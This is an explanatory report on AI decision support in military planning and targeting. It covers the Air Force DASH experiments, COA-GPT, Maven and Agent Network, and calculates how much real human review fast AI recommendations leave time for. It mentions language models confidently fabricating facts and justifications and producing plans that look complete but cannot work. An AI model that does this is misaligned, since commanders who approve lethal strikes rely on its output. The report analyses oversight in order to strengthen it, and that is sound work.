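# Military commanders as supervisors of AI recommendations

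## What does a commander decide, and what would it mean to supervise instead?

Military command is the legal authority to direct armed forces and the responsibility for what those forces do. Commanders have long relied on a staff of officers to gather information, prepare plans and give advice, but the commander decides. Armed forces are now adding AI decision-support systems, which are programs that analyse data and offer assessments, targets or plans to the people who decide on the use of force. Because these programs can produce plans and targets faster than a headquarters can examine them, officers, engineers and lawyers have begun to ask whether a commander who relies on them still decides or mostly oversees a machine.

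What supervision would involve depends on what a commander decides. In an invented example, a colonel commands a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers, organised like an American one. Her division has ordered her to cross a river and hold the far bank within 48 hours, so that a second brigade can pass through and continue the attack.

### Command, control and the staff

*ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, treats command as personal. An individual commands, not a headquarters, and that individual alone is responsible for what the unit does or fails to do. Control is more technical. It means regulating forces to carry out the commander's intent, which includes collecting reports, passing on orders, and calculating movement times and fuel needs. The colonel's staff does much of this work, but only she commands. She may delegate authority to a battalion commander or a staff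 officer, but not responsibility.

The commander's executive officer directs the staff's tasks and oversees the coordinating officers, according to *Staff Positions* (2014). Each coordinating officer looks after a broad field, such as intelligence, operations or supply, and keeps a running estimate, a current judgement of the situation in that field. *Exercising Command and Control*, a chapter of an older Army manual, describes staff officers building these estimates during planning and updating them through preparation and execution. Today the intelligence officer estimates that one enemy battalion is on the far bank, with rocket launchers somewhere behind it. The supply officer estimates that the brigade has fuel for two days and enough bridging equipment for one crossing.

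The brigade is made up of battalions, which are made up of companies of about a hundred soldiers. The brigade belongs to a division, and the division to a corps. Leary (2022), in *Planning to Win the Tactical Level Fights*, places battalion and brigade staffs between the companies and "the operational machines that are division headquarters". Commanders at higher headquarters should look further ahead and give broader guidance, so the division commander has not told the colonel where to cross.

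The Army calls this restraint mission command. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. The approach descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which Helmuth von Moltke promoted in the nineteenth century because he thought no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army also reasons that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions combat requires. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end. The commander writes it personally, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The colonel's might read, "Hold the far bank by the second dawn with the main road open, so that the next brigade can drive through. The road matters more than the bridge." A captain who finds the bridge destroyed can then concentrate on the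 road without asking for new orders.

### From mission to order

The cover of the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, another older manual, lists seven planning steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action (worked-out options for carrying out the mission), analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing the order.

When the division's order arrives, the colonel's staff sends the battalions a warning order so they can start preparing. The staff then works out what the mission requires, including tasks the division did not mention, such as clearing mines from the approach road. The colonel states her intent and gives planning guidance, which the staff uses to develop three courses of action: rush the road bridge before the enemy can blow it up, wade a ford eight kilometres south at night, or build a floating bridge to the north. The staff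 analyses each option move by move in a war game, with one officer playing the enemy, and finds that the northern site lies within rocket range. It then compares the options for speed, expected losses and the chance of keeping the road open. The colonel picks the ford and adds a feint at the road bridge, an idea that came up in the war game. The staff writes the order and the battalions rehearse it.

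A commander may take ten minutes to approve a plan, but by then she has already shaped it several times through her intent, her guidance, the criteria for comparing options and her questions during the war game. *ADP 6-0* defines decision making to include knowing whether to decide at all, and then when and what to decide. A commander who first sees the problem as a finished recommendation has had those questions settled for her.

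Human staffs do not always do this well. The U.S. Army published *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for staffs, to reverse poor planning trends it had observed in training exercises. The handbook states that the process works only if the commander is involved and the staff has mastered it. Any comparison between a machine and a staff should be based on how staffs actually perform.

### From nomination to strike

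Targeting has its own cycle, which a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides into six phases: setting the end state and objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing which capabilities suit them, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. The Army's *FM 3-60* uses four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. For a single target in the colonel's sector, the process is roughly as follows.

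- **Nomination.** A drone camera picks up a vehicle under netting beside a barn, three kilometres beyond the ford. An intelligence analyst nominates it as a rocket launcher.
- **Verification.** Another analyst looks for a second source, such as a radio intercept or a later drone pass, to rule out a grain truck.
- **Legal and civilian-harm review.** The staff checks the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals. A legal adviser considers whether the vehicle is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military advantage. There is a farmhouse 60 metres away, so the staff estimates who is inside and looks at a smaller weapon or a different hour.
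- **Approval.** The colonel approves or refuses, unless the expected harm exceeds a limit above which the division has kept the decision for itself.
- **Strike.** An artillery battery fires.
- **Assessment.** The drone goes back. If the launcher has moved, it returns to the target list; if the shells hit the farmhouse, the brigade has to report that.

These steps catch errors only to the extent that they are independent. If the second analyst confirms the launcher from the same drone frame as the first, the brigade has recorded one observation twice. Software that feeds several steps from one stream of data can cause the same problem without anyone noticing. European forces are still fitting digital tools into such procedures, and *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) puts organisational and procedural adaptation first among its recommendations.

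### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews products on offer and sorts the tasks of AI decision support into three groups. The first is awareness, such as mapping friendly and enemy forces. The second is planning and execution, which includes generating courses of action, selecting artillery targets and matching weapons to them. The third is predicting anything from a worn-out engine part to the outcome of a battle. The review leaves out the physical control of weapons, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm, to concentrate on cases where a person uses the system to make a decision.

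An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over the woods and dives on whichever vehicle matches its stored profile. A program that lists the vehicle by the barn as a probable launcher and pairs it with a gun battery is decision support, because a person must still decide to attack before the battery fires.

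In practice the border is less clear. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations in which one language-model product identifies enemy units, generates courses of action and sends commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. If the human decision in between is one keystroke on a screen that the officer barely reads, the legal category stays the same but the practical difference shrinks. The category alone is therefore weak reassurance, and one has to look at what the officer does.

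Thom Hawkins and Alexander Kott, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that Americans have tried for more than thirty years to build intelligent planning aids, with relatively little success. One Army system of the late 1990s could already turn a sketched course of action into a table of which unit does what and when. Hawkins and Kott attribute some of the difficulty to missing data, because headquarters often had no electronic record of basic facts such as how much fuel each vehicle had.

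### Supervisory control

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is the classic account of a person supervising a machine that does the work. It reviewed how people on the surface could control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. Under supervisory control, a machine with its own sensors and computer runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or gives it new instructions. For example, an operator removing a nut from a bolt records the routine, starts it and watches, rather than steering the arm through every turn. He takes over with the control stick if the thread jams.

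Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At higher levels, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At the next level it carries out that option if the person approves, and at the one after that it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Near the top it acts and reports afterwards, and at the very top it acts without involving the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined this scale by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different level. The colonel's brigade could automate the sorting of drone footage almost completely and leave the choice of crossing site to her.

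Their other point was that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and the new work can be hard. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) examined such jobs in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. They found that the jobs require people to absorb a lot of information quickly and reason from it in fairly complex ways, sometimes with very high stakes.

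Military writers usually reduce all this to two phrases. A machine with a person "in the loop" waits for a human action before acting, while one with a person "on the loop" proceeds unless somebody stops it.

The seabed analogy is limited because supervising is easiest where errors show up quickly, and many of a commander's decisions don't give such quick feedback. The seabed operator can see whether a nut has come off. The colonel learns whether the ford was a good choice a day or two later, after the enemy has reacted to it, and she never learns how the road bridge would have gone.

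### Four roles for the same colonel

Between commanding in the traditional way and watching a machine lie at least two intermediate positions.

| Role | What reaches the commander | What the commander does | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Staff work, with or without software, that follows her guidance | Shapes the options and decides | There is no plan |
| Choosing | A finished set of options that a machine built | Picks one | Nothing goes ahead |
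| Approving | A single recommendation | Accepts or rejects it | Nothing goes ahead |
| Supervising by exception | Only the cases that a rule or a machine has flagged | Sets the rules beforehand, monitors, intervenes | The action goes ahead |

The river crossing as told above is directing, and it would remain so if a program had calculated the fuel or drawn the maps.

Suppose instead that software delivers three crossing plans, with scores, twenty minutes after the division's order. The colonel now chooses among them. She still picks the ford, and the record will look the same. But she doesn't know which sites the program discarded or whether it evaluated a feint, and the scores depend on weights she didn't set.

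A commander in the approving role sees one plan on her screen, to cross the ford at three in the morning, and two buttons, approve and refuse. Refusing is hard because she has no other plan ready and time is limited. Refusing a strike on a single target is easier, since it usually leaves the brigade no worse off than it was an hour before.

Supervising by exception suits targets better than whole plans. Before the operation, the colonel sets a rule that the system may assign guns to any rocket launcher it identifies above a stated level of confidence, provided the launcher is more than 500 metres from a building and not on the no-strike list. The system must refer everything else to her. It refers the launcher by the barn because of the farmhouse. It does not refer one in the woods, and the guns engage that launcher unless somebody intervenes. The crews still load and fire, but nobody has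 weighed that particular target, so the system is now close to an autonomous weapon.

Directing, choosing and approving all count as being "in the loop", so an armed force can move its commanders from directing to approving and still keep a promise to have a human in the loop.

### What differs when the staff work comes from a machine

An experienced officer might object that none of this is new. Field Marshal William Slim, whom *ADP 6-0* quotes, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the Second World War, but he drafted only the paragraph stating his intention. The colonel also relies on others to count the fuel trucks. Supervision by exception has a human precedent too, since under the same manual, subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. Reliance on doubtful models is not new either.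 Commanders have received campaign models for decades, although Probasco and colleagues note that few models of tactics or operations outside pure physics have ever been adequately validated.

The objection is right that unchecked reliance is normal, but it leaves out the grounds on which commanders rely. The U.S. Army bases delegation on competence that commanders have seen for themselves and on trust that grows through shared training and operations. The colonel has worked with her intelligence officer for a year and knows that he overestimates enemy armour. She cannot be that familiar with a program that its maker updated last week. The program may also have learned from data on a different landscape or enemy, and such systems tend to fail when conditions differ from their training, sometimes without any sign that a user would notice.

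A staff can also argue with its commander. Officers who tested the plan in the war game can tell the colonel why they dropped the northern site, and a good officer will tell her when she is wrong. She learns the situation from these exchanges and draws on that knowledge when the plan breaks down. A language model can also answer questions, but CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published a version of the Probasco study, warns that such models may present false information confidently and fabricate justifications, so a fluent answer is poor evidence that the reasoning behind the plan was sound. However, Hawkins and Kott expect decision aids to counter the human habit of thinking mainly of the forces under one's own control, and so to show the commander options that her staff would have missed.

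Staff officers also know, as they write an estimate, that they will answer to the executive officer if it is careless. A program faces no such consequences, and the colonel remains responsible whether the estimate comes from an officer or a program.

A human staff works at roughly the pace its commander can follow. It can prepare perhaps three plans in a night, and she can question the officers who wrote all three before morning. Software can give her any number of plans, but it doesn't increase the number she can question.

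## How fast does AI produce plans and targets, and how good are they?

Some of the most detailed public figures on machine planning come from the U.S. Air Force. Since 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams write small planning programs, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through simulated problems with and without the programs. Their plans are smaller than one for a brigade's river crossing. A typical plan might send two fighters against a missile battery, with a tanker to refuel them and a jammer to blind the enemy's radar.

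### Three experiments in 2025

DASH-1, in April 2025, tested software for an early step in planning. When something appears on the battlefield, the crew has to work out which actions against it (or for it, if it needs rescue or fuel) are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote programs to help with this. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that battle managers first fought a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had without it and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors that the colonel in charge called "on par with human error". The crews got the software only on their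 second attempt, so practice may explain part of the seven-fold gain in speed, though probably not all of it.

DASH-2 followed that summer with a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target that the crew had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, described the result to reporters in September. People using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times as fast per option.

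Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the same team, gave a much lower figure. In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, he said the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast. Neither account explains the gap, but Claude may have timed the program and Ohlund something closer to a crew using it. The final demonstrations compared people alone with people who had the software, and a crew needs time to read the software's output.

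The two accounts of quality also seem to conflict. The official release, Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) But Claude told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* recounts his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. Infrared sensors work poorly through cloud, so the weapon might never find its target. The plan would still look complete on the screen, and an officer who did not know the weapon well could easily approve it.

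Both men could be right, since battle managers make mistakes under pressure too. But comparing error rates leaves out volume. According to the release, the machines generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At an equal error rate, 30 times as many options include 30 times as many bad ones. The release also mentions a case in which 70% of a program's recommendations were valid and one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%. If that program had produced 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would have been invalid before the adjustment and fewer than 600 after it.

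That case supports Claude's confidence that more development time would reduce the errors. It also shows that one rule missing from a program, such as a rule about cloud, spoils every option that depends on it, whereas if three officers plan separately, at least one may take the weather into account.

In DASH-3, in September 2025, people and software had to produce whole courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The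 figure for the best software was 97%.

Ohlund said in the same release that the programs needed less than a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. These figures can't both describe the same measurement, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes. The gain is large either way, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### How far to trust 97% against 48%

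The 97% is the score of the best of several programs, while the 48% is for people in general. The best score among any six or seven contestants overstates how well the group did, particularly if each one attempted only a modest number of problems. A fairer comparison would be between the best program and the best crew, or the typical program and the typical crew. The Air Force's release doesn't include scores for the other programs.

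Ohlund volunteered further limits of the experiment to Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*). The organisers put the operators under time pressure and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training that combined air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators normally work on classified networks with real performance data for their weapons. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the experiment used approximate, unclassified data that the operators had never seen.

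In DASH-3, neither the operators nor the programs had seen the problems before. Both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ran from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating each target. Under pressure, the operators forgot or misremembered much of it, while the best programs retained all of it. The same could happen in war, where tired people also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. DASH-3 does not show how the software would compare with an experienced staff on the kind of operation that staff has rehearsed for a year.

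The winning company had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its program could use before planning began. The planning time of under a minute excludes this work. At a wartime headquarters, someone would have to repeat it whenever an aircraft broke down or a unit reported its fuel in a different format. Missing and untidy data also held back the Army's earlier planning aids, and DASH-3 mostly avoided the problem.

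Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a crew produces an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What "viable" leaves out

Neither the release nor Ohlund's interview defines "viable and tactically valid" or identifies who did the scoring. BidNet Direct reposted an invitation to software companies that was apparently for this experiment. In the task it describes, the program starts with a target already matched with a weapon. It must work out what supporting actions the attack needs and plan the linked events that bring the weapon to the target and leave every participant somewhere sensible afterwards. Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time, force make-up and routes, among other things. Judging from this task, a viable plan was probably one that the available forces could carry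 out within those limits.

That test is useful, and people failed it half the time, but it checks only whether a plan is coherent, and a coherent plan can still lose. Ohlund's list does not include what the enemy would do next, or harm to civilians. The colonel's northern crossing site would very likely pass, since her brigade has the bridging equipment and the time to use it, but her staff turned against it after the war game placed the floating bridge within range of enemy rockets. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so weather entered the exercise only when the organisers announced that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. That makes it difficult to tell whether the software had overcome the fault that Claude described in DASH-2.

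U.S. Army planners traditionally require a course of action to be feasible, acceptable (worth the likely losses), and different in some important way from the other options. The last test is harder to apply when software produces hundreds of options. Ohlund illustrated what machines do well with a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and support needs. A program could generate 40 courses of action by slightly varying that bomber's track, but a commander would perhaps regard only two or three of them as separate choices.

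The participants' descriptions were more modest than the headline figure. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, 2026) that the tools were not perfect, but that operators preferred them to their current methods and would have liked them the next day. She saw the tools as a way for battle managers to consider more options and did not expect them to replace anyone.

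### How a language model writes a course of action

The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH-3 or describe how their programs work. Some of the tools presumably used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, because the Air Force's release discusses the danger that such models will invent facts. *COA-GPT* (2024), by Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describes an earlier research system that uses a large language model to turn a mission into a plan, or "course of action" (COA).

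1. The program assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will respond to. It contains the mission, the commander's intent, a list of friendly units and known enemy ones with their positions, some military doctrine and instructions on the form of the answer. The map goes in as an image if the model accepts images, and otherwise as a written description of roads, rivers and bridges.
2. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to what is likely to follow everything before it. The doctrine in the prompt steers those choices without any retraining of the model.
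3. The answer arrives in a fixed format, with a short description of the plan and an order for each unit, such as moving to a set of coordinates or attacking a particular enemy. Ordinary software can check the format and draw the plan on a map.
4. The commander reads the plan and types a correction, for example "keep the tanks south of the road". The program adds this to the prompt and the model writes a new version.
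5. When the commander approves, the program passes the orders to the units. In COA-GPT's case these were units in a version of the computer game StarCraft II that the researchers had adapted to military purposes.

Goecks and Waytowich found that COA-GPT produced its first plans within seconds. They reported that it produced sound plans more quickly, and adapted more easily to a commander's wishes, than programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting to the score. The fourth step matters most for the commander's role, because a colonel can use it to impose her own idea on the plan, as she would with a human staff. If she skips it because the first version looks good enough, she only approves the system's plan.

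The second step doesn't calculate how much fuel a tank company will burn or simulate the fight. The model writes that the company will cross by dawn because that sentence fits the plan so far. Designers can compensate by connecting the model to a fuel calculator or a simulation, or by telling it to use only figures from a dataset that people have checked. The DASH-3 experiment used its briefing package as such a dataset, and Ohlund's team observed no invented facts. A checked dataset does less to prevent omissions. In the case of the infrared weapon under cloud, the error was a failure to account for the cloud, not a false statement about the weapon.

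A game also has a score, which war does not. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as his case study and warns against planning by whatever can be counted. His main historical example is the American body count in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy dead to please their superiors, the totals gave little indication of the enemy's will to continue, and only 2% of American commanders in a later survey thought the measure effective. A planner that learns or selects its options by a score could similarly find plans that score well but do badly in the field.

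Gallitelli wants planners to keep using numbers. He cites a study of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful for understanding how battles turn out, alongside morale, surprise and training, which are much harder to measure. He is more concerned that predictions based on past wars fail when an enemy does something new. Human staffs have the same problem. Any difference between human and AI planners would lie in whether they can notice that a situation no longer resembles their experience, which experiments like DASH-3 were not designed to test.

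### Joining the steps together

In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, the "Multi-" version of DASH, the Air Force linked three functions that the earlier sprints had tried separately. One program identified and categorised what had appeared, a second matched it with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that different companies wrote the three programs in each simulation, and that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

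Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This is one officer's estimate, but it covers finished work by people using the software, so it is more useful to a headquarters than a 400-fold difference in raw output. People presumably spend much of the remaining time reading, discussing and deciding. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way, and the report contains no accuracy figure.

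Accuracy matters more when programs run in sequence, because later programs build on the output of earlier ones. A high score on one step is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole chain. If each program is right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, three in a row give a sound result about 91% of the time, and 13 in a row about 67%. Real errors will not fit these assumptions exactly. A later program may reject an impossible input, and an officer may catch a mistake between steps if the designers leave a place to check.

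Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint in 2026 in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. These conditions were harder than those in 2025. The release says the experiment confirmed the value of human-machine teams, but it gives no figures for speed or validity.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human in the loop helps create the decision, whereas for a human on the loop the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts, prioritises and sequences them, leaving the person to "just make some final decisions". He uses "on the loop" more loosely than most military writers do, since his human on the loop still has to approve the decision. But that person only chooses from or approves what the software presents,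 after it has ranked the problems and selected the options.

### From a drone picture to a proposed weapon

The best-known American targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to have computers search drone footage for objects of interest. American forces have since used the system in war, including against Iran.

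In the colonel's sector, the system would first take in drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and radio intercepts, each with a time and a position. An image-recognition model trained on many labelled pictures of vehicles would then draw a box around the shape under the netting and label it a rocket launcher with a confidence of, say, 0.82. That score reflects how strongly the image matches the patterns from training. It amounts to an 82% chance of a launcher only if somebody has checked such scores against what was actually there in similar terrain, and a barn in winter may look little like the training pictures.

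The software places the detection on a shared map beside other reports from the same spot, so an analyst looking at the box can also see that a radio transmission came from the barn an hour ago. If the analyst nominates the vehicle, it joins a digital list of targets, and people take each one through verification, legal review and approval. The ranking depends on priorities that the headquarters has entered. A launcher that can reach the ford ranks above a supply truck, and it may rise further if it seems about to move. To propose a weapon, the program checks which guns are in range of the target, what ammunition they hold and how soon each could fire. An officer accepts or changes the proposal, and once the colonel has approved the strike, the order can go to the battery electronically.

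Each of these steps existed before Maven, often with a phone call or retyped coordinates in between. Much of the gain comes from removing those handovers, which depends more on good software and shared data than on advanced AI. Automatic transfer prevents typing errors in the coordinates, but it also carries a wrong label through to the end of the process.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in a long series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), CSET's study of the corps, reports that about 20 people using the system could match the output of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which employed some 2,000. Officials and journalists tend to cite this figure. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

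A hundred-fold reduction in staff is plausible for work that once consisted largely of finding, copying and passing on information. But the comparison is loose, because it is between an exercise and a war two decades earlier, with different communications and a different enemy. It also measures how much a small cell can process, but not how many of the targets were correctly identified, which the colonel would want to know before cutting her own staff.

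### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a more ambitious project. It is meant to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software, to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is in charge, in partnership with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination technology from Lumbra, a newer company. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, previously led Project Maven and later worked at Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon CDAO Cameron Stanley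 on Industry’s Role in AI Push*.

The website of the office, known as CDAO, describes a wide intended scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the department wants to help users through complex decisions while keeping humans in supervisory roles. Predictive targeting could mean estimating where a launcher will be in an hour, as artillery officers have long tried to do. It could also mean identifying people or places as future threats, which would require far stronger evidence. Neither the launch announcement nor MeriTalk's report makes clear which the department intends.

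In its announcement, the Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The first claim is about the system's design, which outsiders could in principle check. Whether commanders remain in charge depends on how many options they receive and how long they have to review them. The Pentagon also promises faster identification, better precision and less risk to civilians, but the announcement gives no test results for any of these.

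It does promise rigorous testing during development, but the office is also under pressure to deliver quickly. When Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced Stanley's appointment, he said the department would now treat barriers in areas including test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also told Stanley's office to define measures of how quickly each of the department's leading AI projects reaches its users, and report on them at least monthly. Agent Network is one of those projects, and its launch announcement sets no target for how often the options it gives commanders should be right.

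## Can people check recommendations that arrive this fast?

In March 2026, eleven days into the American war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. His forces had by then carried out 5,500 strikes, according to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026). A final decision can follow a careful check of the target or a glance at a summary, depending on how much time the reviewers have and how many errors they can find in that time.

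### Where the 86 seconds come from

A writer for War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence, estimated the time per decision at 86 seconds. The writer took a widely cited tempo for the war, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, and spread the strikes evenly over the day.

The result holds only if one person reviews every target in sequence, without a break, and nobody has looked at any of them before the day begins, which isn't how a large headquarters works. With twenty reviewers on duty at all times, each target could get almost 29 minutes of one person's attention. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* also assumes a single reviewer when it converts the XVIII Airborne Corps's hourly goal into one decision every 3.6 seconds.

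Staffs can also check targets such as an airbase or a radar station months before a war. Israeli intelligence services had spent years watching hacked traffic cameras in Tehran and listening to senior officials, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder, a technology news site. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, notes that the Israeli military announced that it hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign, after which the number dropped to 280. The drop suggests that Israel had compiled much of the first day's list in advance. In Iran, Harding's total averages 500 strikes a day, half the rate used to calculate the 86 seconds.

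Other corrections reduce the time available for each target. Reviewers must also examine the targets they end up refusing, which a count of strikes leaves out. Several people usually look at each target, and British forces add a policy adviser, who considers whether a lawful strike is also wise. If four people have to see every target, twenty reviewers have about seven minutes each per target, instead of the 29 they would have if only one person had to see it. Some targets also can't be checked months ahead, such as a rocket launcher that arrived beside the barn an hour ago.

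However, the assumption of a single reviewer may be correct for the approval step. If the colonel's division commander kept every approval for himself, 1,000 strikes a day would leave him 86 seconds for each, even if he worked around the clock. However long his staff had spent on each strike, he would be reading summaries. Commanders avoid this by delegating, as the division did when it let the colonel approve strikes below a set level of expected harm. The 86-second figure is therefore useful for judging the risk of leaving approval with one person, but it is a poor estimate of how long a staff examines a target.

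### Fifty errors in a thousand

Adding reviewers gives a headquarters more review time, but it still has to choose how to use that time. Suppose software gives the division 1,000 target recommendations in a day, and 50 of them are wrong. Eight reviewers working ten hours each have 4,800 minutes. A proper review, which includes consulting a second source and checking who lives nearby, takes 15 minutes.

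The reviewers could take a quick look at every recommendation, spending 4.8 minutes on each. Or they could review by exception, looking only at flagged cases. They would then have time to review 320 recommendations properly, and the other 680 would go ahead unexamined. The outcome depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches. Here it is 30% for a quick look and 80% for a proper review.

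| How the reviewers spend their 80 hours | Errors in the reviewed pile | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, for 4.8 minutes each | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 320 at random, for 15 minutes each | 16 | about 13 | about 37 |
| 320 from a sort that captures 60% of the errors | 30 | 24 | 26 |

Review by exception catches 80% of the errors that the sort sends to reviewers, while the quick look catches 30% of all errors. Review by exception therefore catches more errors if the sort sends reviewers more than 37.5% of them (0.30 ÷ 0.80), regardless of the total number. Random picking would send 32%, so the sort needs to be only a little better than chance.

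The threshold depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch in a quick look. If they caught half the errors in 4.8 minutes, the sort would have to capture 62.5% of all errors. If they caught only a fifth, reviewing even a random sample would catch more errors than quickly reviewing everything.

Sorting recommendations for review can also catch fewer errors than selecting them at random. The obvious method is to send people the recommendations with the lowest confidence scores. This works for blurred images but not for errors that don't lower the score. A program with no rule about cloud, like the one in the Air Force's second experiment, would rate an infrared weapon as highly on a cloudy day as on a clear one. If sorting by confidence put only 20% of the errors in the reviewed pile, 42 of the 50 errors would pass.

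A second program might sort recommendations better, provided it fails in different ways from the first. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "live red team" that tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Probasco and colleagues describe a related programme, REASON, which the American intelligence agencies' research arm was already funding by 2024 and which is meant to challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions. Neither source gives the share of real errors that such a program flags, which a headquarters would need to know.

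Random checks are still useful because they can reveal a fault that the sort misses. Suppose all 50 errors come from the missing rule about cloud. One reviewer who spends the whole shift on 40 randomly chosen recommendations has about an 80% chance of catching at least one error. If she recognises the pattern, the staff can search for the rest.

The commander can also hold the unreviewed 680 until somebody has time to check them. Only about three errors then pass from the random sample of 320, but the campaign slows down. Whether the division can tolerate the delay depends on what the enemy does with the extra hours, and a staff that bought software for its speed will be reluctant to try it.

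The example treats each recommendation as simply right or wrong. That suits the vehicle by the barn, which either is a launcher or isn't, but it suits plans less well because no review can establish where the enemy will move next. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin. A thousand tosses will show that heads comes up half the time but won't help anyone predict the next toss. A reviewer can check whether a plan ignores the fuel state or the rockets in range, but whether the plan works will still depend partly on chance.

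### What people do with wrong advice

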